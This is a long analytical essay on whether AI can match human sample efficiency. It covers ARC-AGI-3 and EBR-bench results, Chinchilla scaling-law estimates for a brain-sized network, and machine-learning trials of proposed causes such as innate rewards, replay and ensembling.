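Large language models already have a great deal of knowledge, so researchers can test how fast they learn something new. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small game-like worlds with no instructions. A player has to act to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. People can solve all of these worlds. The score takes into account how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that eventually wins by trying everything gets little credit.

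The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its release was 0.50%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Both results used the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% score as the fair comparison between models.

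At least on this kind of task, a trained model can now come much closer to using as few actions as a person than it could six months earlier. It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from a better general ability to learn, because developers may also have trained newer models on more puzzles and games of this type, which would be like giving a player more practice beforehand. The difference between the two harnesses suggests that a large part of the remaining problem was remembering what had already happened in the session.

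Some abstract puzzles may also favour people more than they appear to. The earlier ARC puzzles show patterns on coloured grids. People see shapes and objects in these grids without effort, but a language model may receive them as rows of numbers. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats the puzzles as images rather than text, and gets good results from a network trained only on the puzzles.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* is a much longer learning test. Models play a little-known board game ten times, and only the last two playthroughs count towards the score. The player must discover 21 objectives, and an experienced person needs two to four hours for each playthrough. A model can't keep ten playthroughs in its input at once, so it has to rely on notes and summaries of earlier play.

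Between mid-July and mid-August 2026, 15 people played under similar conditions, through a text interface built on the same game engine. Two dropped out. The best human score so far is 21 out of 21. Epoch had found little sign of learning in early models, whose scores stayed well below an expert's. Astra scores above the human median on average and occasionally matches the best players.

The final score alone is a poor measure of learning speed, because a model could be good at the game from the start. To measure the gain from practice, Epoch also runs the model with only two playthroughs, tells it to do its best immediately, and subtracts that score from the score after ten. In July 2026 the gain was about zero or negative. By October, it was 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting and 2 to 3 for other leading models.

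This is better evidence of learning than a high score, and it shows a real change within a few months. It doesn't yet give a ratio between people and models. For people, Epoch subtracts the score on the first two playthroughs from the score on the last two, because each person can play for the first time only once. That could exaggerate people's gain if they didn't try hard at first, although Epoch saw no sign of this in the records. The players were a small group recruited through the organisers' contacts, and some had played the game before.

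The setup may make models look worse than they are. Generality Labs, which audited the test, argued that the arrangements for notes and summaries held models back, and that models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. It recommended making models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the skill. It had already given models 18 playthroughs and found that the extra practice made little difference. The setup may also favour people because a person who has played ten times remembers things they didn't think to write down.

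Astra's first results also depended on a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch banned the card for later runs, including the one that produced Astra's published score, and checked that several other leading models did about as well without it.

### Fast learning after slow training

ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench measure in-context learning, not the efficiency of training. Suppose a model trained on 4 × 10^13 tokens learns to use a new programming tool from a 10,000-token manual. If a better training method produced the same model from a tenth of the data, the model would still need the same manual, so its score on a test of in-context learning would not change.

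Conversely, a developer could spend ten times as much on training and get a model whose in-context learning is twice as efficient, meaning that it learns new games in half as many moves. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% therefore doesn't measure how much closer AI training has come to the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing.

BabyLM gives a rough idea of how much text a model needs before it can learn from examples in its input. The organisers wanted to test models by showing them a few examples of a task, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't learn from the examples reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the internal mechanisms needed for this in-context learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 20 to 40 times as much text as the larger BabyLM track allows. Frank's board-game example suggests that children need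 less. Olsson and colleagues didn't look for the smallest amount of text that would work, so a different training method might need less. By this comparison, though, people need much less language than models do to learn how to learn from examples.

### What equal data and knowledge leave unexplained

In the chick experiments, EMPA's games and BLiMP's tests of common grammar, the difference in sample efficiency was small or absent once researchers made the conditions more alike. This suggests that much of the apparent gap comes from unequal data or unequal prior knowledge. None of these results supports a remaining gap as large as the 100,000-fold difference in the number of words that people and leading models learn from.

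The remaining gap is mostly in applying what was learned in one setting to another. Models trained on as many words as a child encounters handle rare constructions poorly, the model trained on a child's video struggles with unfamiliar pictures of familiar things, and EfficientZero V2 does poorly in games that require exploration. These failures may come from the learning algorithm. They may also come from missing experience, because none of the models trained from scratch had a child's full mix of words, sights, actions and replies from other people. Nobody has measured the remaining gap well enough to express it in orders of magnitude.

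The experiments also don't equalise computation, and the machines use less of it. The 2025 version of GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words has 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens during training, including repeats. At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 10^18 FLOP. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does that much in about 20 minutes, and a five-year-old's brain has done more than 100,000 times as much since birth. Most of that went into things other than grammar, but even 1% of it would be over 1,000 times GPT-BERT's total.

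BabyLM models are therefore less sample efficient than children but, on common grammar, probably more compute efficient. Making up for the shortage of data with more computation isn't simple. Gülbahar and colleagues found that standard models trained on 10 million words got worse beyond a few tens of millions of parameters, because they fitted the training text too closely. More passes over the text also made them worse. RecursiveGPT uses extra computation to send each word through the same layer 16 or 24 times. Its average score over three tests was less than 1 point higher than that of the best standard model.

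## What language-model scaling laws predict for a brain-sized network

The brain has about 10^14 synapses, roughly 20 times the 5 trillion parameters that Patel guesses the leading models have. Larger networks need less data to reach a given error, so people may learn from little data simply because their brains are so large. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data, can be used to calculate how much size could explain. Forethought uses the same formula to argue that the brain trains inefficiently, which would mean that software could become much more efficient than the brain.

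### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error due to the network's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited training.

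The remaining letters are constants that researchers find by fitting the formula to results. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the results from Hoffmann's team, using the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the team's constants did not fit them well. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its own fitting program had stopped too early.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
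| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

The corrected constants imply that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) arrives at nearly the same constants as Besiroglu and colleagues, but finds that more flexible statistical methods fit the data better. One likely reason is that the formula leaves out any interaction between model size and data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this omission causes errors of several percent for models with unusually many or few tokens per parameter. Its proposed law adds the same two terms but raises the sum to a fitted power. All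 of these fits describe models trained on text.

### How much data unlimited size could save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the formula to argue that size does not explain human sample efficiency. He says that even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed to reach the same loss by only a factor of about 10.

His calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, meaning one with the lowest loss possible for its training compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with compute fixed, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. That change lowers the size term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent. At the optimum, the two effects cancel out:

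α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. In an infinitely large network the size term is zero, so the data term can grow by that factor without changing the loss. Because the data term shrinks only as D^β, the amount of data can fall by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This comes to 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, so Patel's figure is slightly generous. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large network would need about 190 billion tokens to match it, nearly 1,000 times what Patel's adult has heard and read. A network with 10^14 parameters would need 210 billion, so making the network larger than the brain would save little more.

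Patel puts the human advantage at thousands to millions of times, or three to six OOMs. Size accounts for less than one of them.

The saving is larger for models trained on more tokens than is compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train many models this way to get a small model that is cheap to run. If Chinchilla had trained on 14 trillion tokens, unlimited size would have cut its data needs by a factor of 31, or 1.5 OOMs. Size would then explain more of the gap, but most of it would remain.

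Patel adds that different constants would not change the nature of the result. This is true of E, A and B, which drop out of the calculation, but the exponents matter a great deal. If both were 0.1, a network of unlimited size would need about 1,000 times less data, and if both were 0.05, about a million times less. But with exponents that low, extra data would hardly help. At 0.05, doubling the data would reduce the data term by only 3%, compared with 22% at the corrected value.

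The alternative fits mostly point the other way. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits each model size separately, the data exponent is usually between 0.3 and 0.6. If the size exponent equals the data exponent, the saving falls from 10 to 3 across that range. The extra power in Videau's law cancels out, so the same expression gives the saving, using that law's own exponents. An earlier law by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) has a similar form. The exponents that Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) quote for it in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* give a saving of only 2.25.

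Real networks might not achieve even these savings. The formula assumes that a bigger network never does worse, but Gülbahar and colleagues' BabyLM models got worse once they were too large for their 10 million words of training text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the formula adjusted for scarce data and notes that this version also wrongly assumes that loss on new text never rises.

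### Whether the brain is undertrained

Forethought applies the formula to the brain directly. It treats the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and counts one data point per second for 30 years, or 10^9 in total. At Chinchilla's ratio, a network that large should train on 2 × 10^15 tokens. The brain therefore looks severely undertrained, and a smaller network with more data should be able to match it with much less computation. With the corrected constants, the calculation goes as follows:

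1. Training the brain takes 6 × 10^14 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the usual estimate of 10^24.
2. Its size term is 482/(10^14)^0.3478 = 0.007, and its data term is 2,085/(10^9)^0.3658 = 1.064. Together they make 1.071.
3. In a compute-optimal model with the same total, the size term is 0.549 and the data term is 0.522. Solving for N and D gives 290 million parameters and 7.0 billion tokens.
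4. Training that model takes 6 × 290 million × 7.0 billion = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.
5. The saving is a factor of about 49,000, or 4.7 OOMs.

The original constants give 350 million parameters, 8.3 billion tokens and a saving of 4.5 OOMs, which is the figure Forethought reports from code that Besiroglu wrote. (The model sizes are new arithmetic from the published constants, since Forethought's text states only the saving.)

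Forethought estimates from this a gain of 10 to 100,000 times, the largest item in its list of reasons software could become more efficient than the brain. Language models have gained far less from better allocation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4. But those models started much closer to the optimum. GPT-3 had about 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 0.00001 in Forethought's estimate for the brain.

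### Testing the formula on people

Step 3 also implies that, if the brain followed this formula, an educated adult would be about as capable as a language model with 290 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens. Models like that can write grammatical sentences, but they can't do an adult's job.

Chinchilla's training took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the brain's total in step 1. By this formula, a learner that used the brain's computation optimally would therefore end up about as good as Chinchilla, a 2022 model that answered 67.5% of the questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Chinchilla could not have replaced a competent professional, so people already outperform the ideally trained brain that the formula describes.

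The formula also predicts that a network with a thousandth of the brain's synapses would do almost as well, with a loss of 2.95 instead of 2.89. Synapses take energy to build and run, so it would be strange for evolution to have kept so many if most of them did so little.

The formula predicts loss, and people are poor at predicting the next token. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) tested people on ordinary web text and found that they did worse than GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019. The formula's prediction for the brain may therefore not be too pessimistic about loss. But a forecaster wants to know how efficiently AI could learn to do research, and a person is much better at research than a model with the same loss. This makes the efficiency gain at equal loss a poor guide to the gain at equal skill.

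The brain is also far outside the range of the experiments. It has 6,000 times as many parameters as Hoffmann's largest models and a fifth as many data points as the smallest training sets. Kricheli and colleagues calculate that Hoffmann's runs had between 0.036 and 341 tokens per parameter, so the lowest of these ratios is 3,600 times the brain's. They also show that fitted laws can extrapolate badly to ratios that the experiments didn't cover. Even for ordinary language models at the largest scales, Videau and colleagues find that the best ratios given by the Chinchilla formula and their own differ by up to 100-fold.

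Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because the formula couldn't match their unusually high losses. Nobody knows why those runs had such high losses. With the constants they give for a fit that includes the five runs, the brain is equivalent to a model with 220 million parameters trained on 6.3 billion tokens, so leaving them out makes little difference. But if very large networks with very little data generally do worse than predicted, an ordinary language model built like the brain would be even further from human ability.

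The brain evidently does not follow this curve. The 4.5 OOMs are the distance between two points on the curve, so that figure may not apply to the brain either. Forethought acknowledges that the brain may have "a completely different optimal scaling", but still considers it very plausible that the brain is undertrained, because animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years. That could well be true, but we can't infer from it how much computation longer training would save.

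### Changing the assumptions

A synapse may not be equivalent to one parameter. If it is equivalent to many, as the work on dendrites might suggest, neither result changes much. The first calculation already allows unlimited parameters. In the second, the limited number of parameters adds only 0.007 to the predicted loss, so more parameters could lower it by at most that amount.

A different exponent would matter more. If the brain's data exponent were 0.46 instead of 0.37, with the other constants unchanged, a network with 10^14 parameters and 10^9 data points would match Chinchilla's loss, and better allocation would save 2.5 OOMs instead of 4.7. This modest change in one unmeasured number would remove more than 2 OOMs of the supposed room for improvement. A higher exponent would also mean that the brain learns differently from Hoffmann's models, as Patel concludes. Training methods designed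 for very large networks and little data might follow a better scaling curve too.

The remaining possibility is that each second of experience contains more than one token's worth of data. Forethought counts one data point per second by convention, and the brain does the same amount of computation however its experience is counted. The table therefore keeps the brain's total at 6 × 10^23 FLOP and uses the corrected constants.

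| Data points per second | Compute-optimal model with the same loss | Its training compute | Compared with the brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 290 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 4.7 OOMs less |
| 10 | 3.2 billion parameters, 69 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.7 OOMs less |
| 100 | 34 billion parameters, 650 billion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.7 OOMs less |
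| 1,000 | 340 billion parameters, 5.8 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 OOMs more |

Patel estimates that all of a person's experience amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which is close to the third row. At 4 bits per token, the optic nerve figures would give about 3 million tokens per second, and the lifetime total would be far above the last row.

Assuming more data points per second makes the formula's prediction for people more believable, but it also shrinks the saving from better allocation. At 100 per second, the brain would be roughly comparable to a good language model from 2022, and better allocation would save only a factor of about 4. At 1,000 per second, the brain would train more efficiently than the best-allocated language model, though many people would still consider its predicted ability too low for an adult. The 4.5-OOM saving therefore depends on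 assuming one data point per second, which is also why the formula's prediction is so far below people's real ability.

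## Proposed causes of human sample efficiency, and trials of them in machine learning

Size alone may not explain human sample efficiency. Other proposed causes include inherited structure, innate rewards, mental rehearsal and better learning rules, and machine-learning researchers have tried some version of most of them. A forecaster needs to know whether each trial also reduced training computation.

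### What a genome can pass on

A common explanation is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining and a newborn inherits the result. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel objects that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which counts a full byte for each base pair.) Storing one bit for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

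The argument rules out inheriting synapses one by one, but a short code can still carry strong assumptions. Suppose a network turns one image of 100 by 100 pixels into another. If every output pixel has its own connection to every input pixel, the network has 100 million weights to learn. A programmer can instead specify that each output pixel depends only on a three-by-three patch of the input, and that every output pixel uses the same nine weights. That rule takes one sentence to state, and it builds in the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears.

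*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) describes the genome as a compact set of rules from which the brain organises itself. The visual cortex has cells that detect edges, and the auditory cortex has a map of pitches, before either has learned any particular task. The paper suggests that AI developers could train networks on much less data by starting from structured networks instead of random ones.

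People seem to inherit fewer finished skills than many animals. Gwern Branwen (2026), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, notes that some prey animals can run within hours of birth, while a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling. So what humans inherit probably helps mainly by making later learning easier. That fits Patel's view that evolution found good settings for the learning process, and that the brain learns the equivalent of a model's parameters within a lifetime.

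### Teaching assumptions with artificial data

Nobody knows how to write down the right assumptions for learning language, so some researchers have tried to teach them to models with artificial data. A method that Lee and colleagues published in 2026 uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold one of a few symbols. At every step, a small network with random weights computes each cell's next symbol from the symbols around it. A language model first learns to predict how the symbols change in many such grids, each with a different hidden rule, and then trains on text.

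*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post by Samuel Knoche, reports that about 160 million artificial tokens lowered the models' perplexity, another measure of how badly they predict text, by up to 6%. The models also learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Knoche therefore presents the method as improving both sample efficiency and compute efficiency.

A retest has since cast doubt on this. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced the result and got a 5.4% improvement. They then reduced the random values that represent tokens at the start of training. Models improved with or without the artificial data, but those without it improved more, and the difference between them disappeared.

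Stern and colleagues also compared methods that used the same total computation. Using 1% to 10% of it on artificial data never led to better predictions than using all of it on text, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to train the model on them repeatedly.

The artificial data did help when training on it was added to a fixed amount of training on text. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much as a child gets, models made better predictions if they had first trained on cellular automata or nested brackets. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. A short program can therefore provide useful assumptions to a learner that has very little text, but so far only with extra computation.

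### Innate rewards

Evolution may also have passed on goals for learning. Adam Marblestone, a researcher whom Patel interviewed, argues that these goals were evolution's more important discovery. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions and repeats the ones that bring rewards. If the only reward is for winning, the learner gets no feedback until its first win. Innate rewards for food, social approval or seeing something new provide feedback much earlier, and they could take up little space in a genome.

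The brain clearly has signals of this kind. Zador and colleagues describe how dopamine neurons broadcast the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. This signal controls how much synapses change in some brain regions. Noradrenaline signals novelty and makes an animal more likely to explore. Recent experiments show that the dopamine signal varies between regions, so it probably carries more than a single number.

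The best evidence from machine learning is about curiosity. In some Atari games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that acts at random almost never scores. The LessWrong post cites Agent57, which got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known set. Agent57 played for far longer than the two hours that Atari 100k allows, so its results are better evidence that curiosity makes hard games learnable than that curiosity makes learning fast.

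According to Knoche, Byrnes studies reward design to make AI safer but doubts that rewards explain much of the gap. He attributes most of the gap to a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has discovered yet.

Good inherited rewards or structure should save both data and training computation, because the learner needs fewer examples and does little extra work on each. Most of the effort goes into finding them. Knoche expects curiosity to be fairly easy to reproduce, but thinks developers would have to use some computation to search for the more particular human drives. That search would be part of research, so it would delay the gain without adding to the final training run.

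### World models, imagination and replay

A learner with a world model can predict the results of its actions, so it can practise in imagination. It can then learn from the same real experience many times.

Brains seem to do something similar. According to Zador and colleagues, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can record an episode from one or a few exposures, while the cortex learns slowly from many. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent activity and gradually transfers the memory to the cortex. Keeping fast and slow learning in separate places lets a person remember today's events without overwriting what they already know.

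A brain has limited time for replay. At normal speed, someone who is awake for 16 hours and asleep for 8 could replay at most half of their waking hours during sleep. A commenter on Knoche's post suggested that unconscious simulations might run orders of magnitude faster than real life, but Byrnes said he didn't find that plausible.

One impressive trial is Dreamer 4, an agent from 2025 that learned to play Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. Only 100 of those hours needed a record of which keys the player had pressed. The agent learned to predict how the picture would change in response to the player's actions, then practised inside those predictions. It learned to collect diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions, without ever practising in the real game. According to the LessWrong post, Dreamer 4 did much better than earlier agents that had used 100 times as much data.

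Knoche gives no compute figures for Dreamer 4, so the hundredfold reduction in data can't be converted into a reduction in computation. He expects a more general system of this kind to do far more computation per real experience than current models do. EfficientZero V2, the Atari-playing agent, also uses extra computation to reanalyse its old games.

A system can also have a world model and still need a lot of data. Waymo and Tesla train their driving software in learned simulators, yet they have collected far more driving data than any person could. Knoche attributes this mainly to the small in-car computer, which in current Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 synapses for each of those parameters.

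Language-model training has no close equivalent to this kind of practice. After pretraining, a model makes real attempts at problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Some developers have models practise conversations with simulated users, but nobody has shown a general world model that a language model could train inside.

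One reason, as a commenter on the LessWrong post points out, is that running a command on a computer is more accurate than imagining the result, and often uses fewer resources. Imagination would help more with slow tasks, such as an experiment that involves training another large model. The same commenter thinks today's world models also need to plan in steps of different lengths. Someone planning a trip thinks about getting to the airport rather than about every footstep, but most game-playing agents predict one move at a time.

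### Getting more out of the same text

The simplest counterpart to replay in language models is to train on the same text more than once. Up to about four passes, this works almost as well as training on new text. Four passes over a billion tokens take the same amount of computation as one pass over four billion, so repeating text can cut the need for data by up to a factor of four without adding computation.

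Additional passes over the same data help less and eventually do harm, but the number of useful passes depends on the training settings. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), choosing a better batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters) increased that number from 8 to 20 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 40 to 112 for one with 153 million.

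Another approach, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, creates new text from the old. It has three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the training text.
2. Train a model to write the second document of each pair from the first.
3. Use that model to write new documents, and mix them into the final training run.

To write the second document, the model has to infer what idea it shares with the first. Ordinary training, which treats documents separately, doesn't teach this directly. The LessWrong post reports that models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, did better than models trained only on repeats of the original text. Their gain was up to about 60% of what they would have gained from 20 times more unique text. All the final training runs used the same number of tokens, but finding the pairs, training the model that writes the new documents, and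 generating those documents took additional computation.

### Large networks trained on little data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if computation were unlimited. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's estimate of what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

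With standard settings, larger networks and more passes over the training text soon stopped helping because the models fitted the text too closely. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Using much more weight decay solved this. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so the network retains only what the data keeps reinforcing. The best setting for the larger networks was about 30 times the usual one, and with that change every increase in size improved the results. Branwen mentions a theory that sleep has a similar effect by weakening all of the brain's synapses together.

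Kim and colleagues also trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Ensembling probably helps because each network learns different features of the text.

| Method | Loss with 200 million tokens | Predicted saving in data | Measured saving in data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard settings | 3.75 | – | – |
| More weight decay | 3.43, if size were unlimited | 2.3 times | 2.1 times |
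| More weight decay and ensembling | 3.17, if size and number of networks were unlimited | 5.2 times | 3.75 times |

The measured savings come from one network with 1.4 billion parameters and from an ensemble of five. The predicted savings are extrapolations, so they deserve less confidence. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but when Kim and colleagues trained a single network partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

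In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with 100 million tokens and a network of 1.8 billion parameters. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. They saved a copy of the network at the end of each cycle and used the copies as the ensemble, so they didn't have to train each member from scratch. Each new copy also learned from the previous copy's predictions, which contain information missing from the text alone about which wrong words were nearly right. The method was about 12 times as data efficient as the baseline after 256 passes in total, and about 12.9 times after 960.

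A 12.9-fold saving in data is 1.1 orders of magnitude, while the gap between the number of words people and leading models learn from is about five. The saving is still larger than the sevenfold saving that the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts for a model of unlimited size. The baselines differ, but the comparison suggests that changes to training can save more data than increasing model size can.

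Mandal and colleagues matched an ordinary ensemble, another data-saving method, in 56 passes through the data instead of 256, which reduced computation. Their method still takes more computation than normal training. In 256 passes, it processes 25.6 billion tokens. A baseline that read 12 times as much text once would process 1.2 billion. If both used the same network, the method would take about 21 times as much computation to reach the same result.

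These comparisons also depend on how well researchers tuned the baseline, as the retest of cellular automata showed. Earlier work had found that diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order, learned more from scarce text than ordinary models did. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that with much stronger weight decay for both, the two models had close losses on 100 million tokens, 3.42 for the ordinary model and 3.48 for the diffusion model.

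### Branwen's catapulting proposal

Branwen thinks that networks need to be much larger than they are now, and that developers should train them in a way that looks bad until near the end. He starts from a phenomenon called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorises its training examples and gets nearly every new problem wrong. If training continues long enough, it sometimes begins to solve new problems because it has learned the general method.

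His explanation is that ordinary training stops at the nearest solution that works, which usually relies heavily on memorisation. A high learning rate can "catapult" the network out of that solution, and a very large network has more paths to a better one. He proposes training a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words of carefully chosen, varied text while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate.

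He argues mostly by analogy. People forget most of what they read but apply ideas flexibly, whereas language models can recite whole pages and still make baffling mistakes. Children also develop in spurts, with periods of odd errors, a little like a network whose learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. Each of these observations has many other possible explanations.

Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on 100 million words would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP per pass. Twelve passes would take about 10^24 FLOP, the usual estimate for a human upbringing, and a thousand passes would take less computation than Epoch AI estimates for Claude Opus 4. So if catapulting worked within a few dozen passes, it would bring both the data and the computation close to human levels. But grokking often takes very many passes even on toy problems, and nobody seems to have tried it on a language model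 of this size.

Branwen suggests tests that need less compute. One is to train small models on arithmetic, set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, and see whether catapulting makes errors on those problems fall faster as training increases. Mandal and colleagues' experiment combines several of his ingredients, including a network that is large for the amount of text, heavy regularisation and a cycling learning rate. Combining many copies improved results steadily, with no sudden jump. Kim and colleagues likewise found that results improved smoothly with size. These findings give little support to the idea that a jump is necessary, though they don't refute Branwen, whose networks would be thousands of times larger.

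### Choosing experiences and continuing to learn

Children can choose what to look at and what to ask, while a language model usually trains on whatever text comes next. In theory, choosing examples well can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For example, a learner can find a cut-off point on a scale with a million steps in 20 tests if it always tests the middle of the remaining range, but it would need about a million random examples.

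Branwen doubts that this explains human efficiency, because children don't choose very well. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new computer game more or less at random. He has a point, but children could choose badly compared with an ideal learner and still do better than they would with random text. Choosing text that the model was uncertain about did help in the BabyLM Challenge, but those results don't suggest that it could reduce the data needed by several OOMs.

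Choosing also takes computation. A model uses 2 FLOP per parameter to read a token and 6 to train on it, so reading ten passages and training only on the best one takes 4.3 times as much computation as training on a random one. To justify this, the chosen passage has to improve the model more than four random ones would. Using a smaller model to choose would reduce the computation needed.

Most AI systems, unlike people, stop learning when training ends. Zador and colleagues regard long inputs and searchable documents as workarounds, because neither changes what the model knows in the long run. Further training does, but it can damage older knowledge. For example, the models that Stern and colleagues trained on artificial data lost the skills they had learned from it once they moved on to text. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented this, much as replay may do for people.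 But the mixing didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of text, so preventing forgetting doesn't necessarily speed up learning.

### Learning rules other than backpropagation

Nearly all modern neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error by passing the error backwards through the network. Brains probably don't do this, because it requires separate forward and backward phases, precise coordination between layers, and error signals that mirror the forward connections.

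Researchers have proposed learning rules that a brain could plausibly follow, such as predictive coding and equilibrium propagation. Knoche reports that many of them require running the network several times before each adjustment or adding extra networks alongside the main one, and that none matches backpropagation on the largest tasks. Branwen agrees, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that GPT-4 may have a better learning algorithm than people do. The brain's own rule is still unknown, so these results show only that researchers haven't found a rule better than backpropagation.

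Methods for turning backpropagation's error signals into parameter changes have improved more. Knoche mentions Muon, a recent method that makes models more sample efficient. But he thinks researchers have searched this area too thoroughly to have missed a gain of several orders of magnitude.

### When saving data costs computation

Knoche concludes from trials like these that saving data usually requires more computation. He expects the exceptions to become rarer as researchers use up the easy gains. He therefore thinks that training an AGI will probably take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer graphics card could provide.

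Improving sample efficiency therefore does not necessarily improve training compute efficiency. The table compares each trial with ordinary training that reaches a similar result. Its last three rows come from experiments described earlier in this section or below.

| Trial | Effect on data | Effect on training computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to four passes over the text | Up to 4 times less | About the same |
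| Cellular automata before text | Helps only when text is very scarce | More |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Much less | More |
| Mandal and colleagues' method, 256 passes | 12 times less | Perhaps 21 times more |
| Dreamer 4 | 100 times less | Unknown |
| Ensemble for mathematics training | 17.5 times less | Possibly less, depending on the number of passes |
| Smaller batches for mathematics training | Less | Less |
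| Smaller starting values for tokens | Less | Less |

Kim and colleagues gave an existing model with 3 billion parameters further training on mathematical text. With 4 billion tokens and the usual settings, it averaged 30.6% on three tests. Smaller batches raised this to 34.5% without more data or computation. An ensemble of four models that each made several passes over those 4 billion tokens scored 40.4%, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. Counting repeats, the ensemble processed slightly fewer tokens than the single model if each member made four passes (64 billion), and more if each made five (80 billion).

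The clearest improvements in both kinds of efficiency therefore came from better batch sizes and starting values, which have little to do with the brain. These improvements were also fairly small. The trials that saved the most data either used much more computation or are described in sources that include no comparison of computation.

Byrnes disputes what these methods show about people. In his comments on Knoche's post, he calls repeated passes and imagined practice "somewhat off-topic" for that comparison, for the same reason that he counts AlphaZero's imagined games. He grants that the brain could be like an enormous language model, and that its size would then explain both its sample efficiency and why AI hasn't matched it. But he doesn't believe this, partly because brains keep learning, plan with world models and have cortical circuits that look nothing like a language model's layers.

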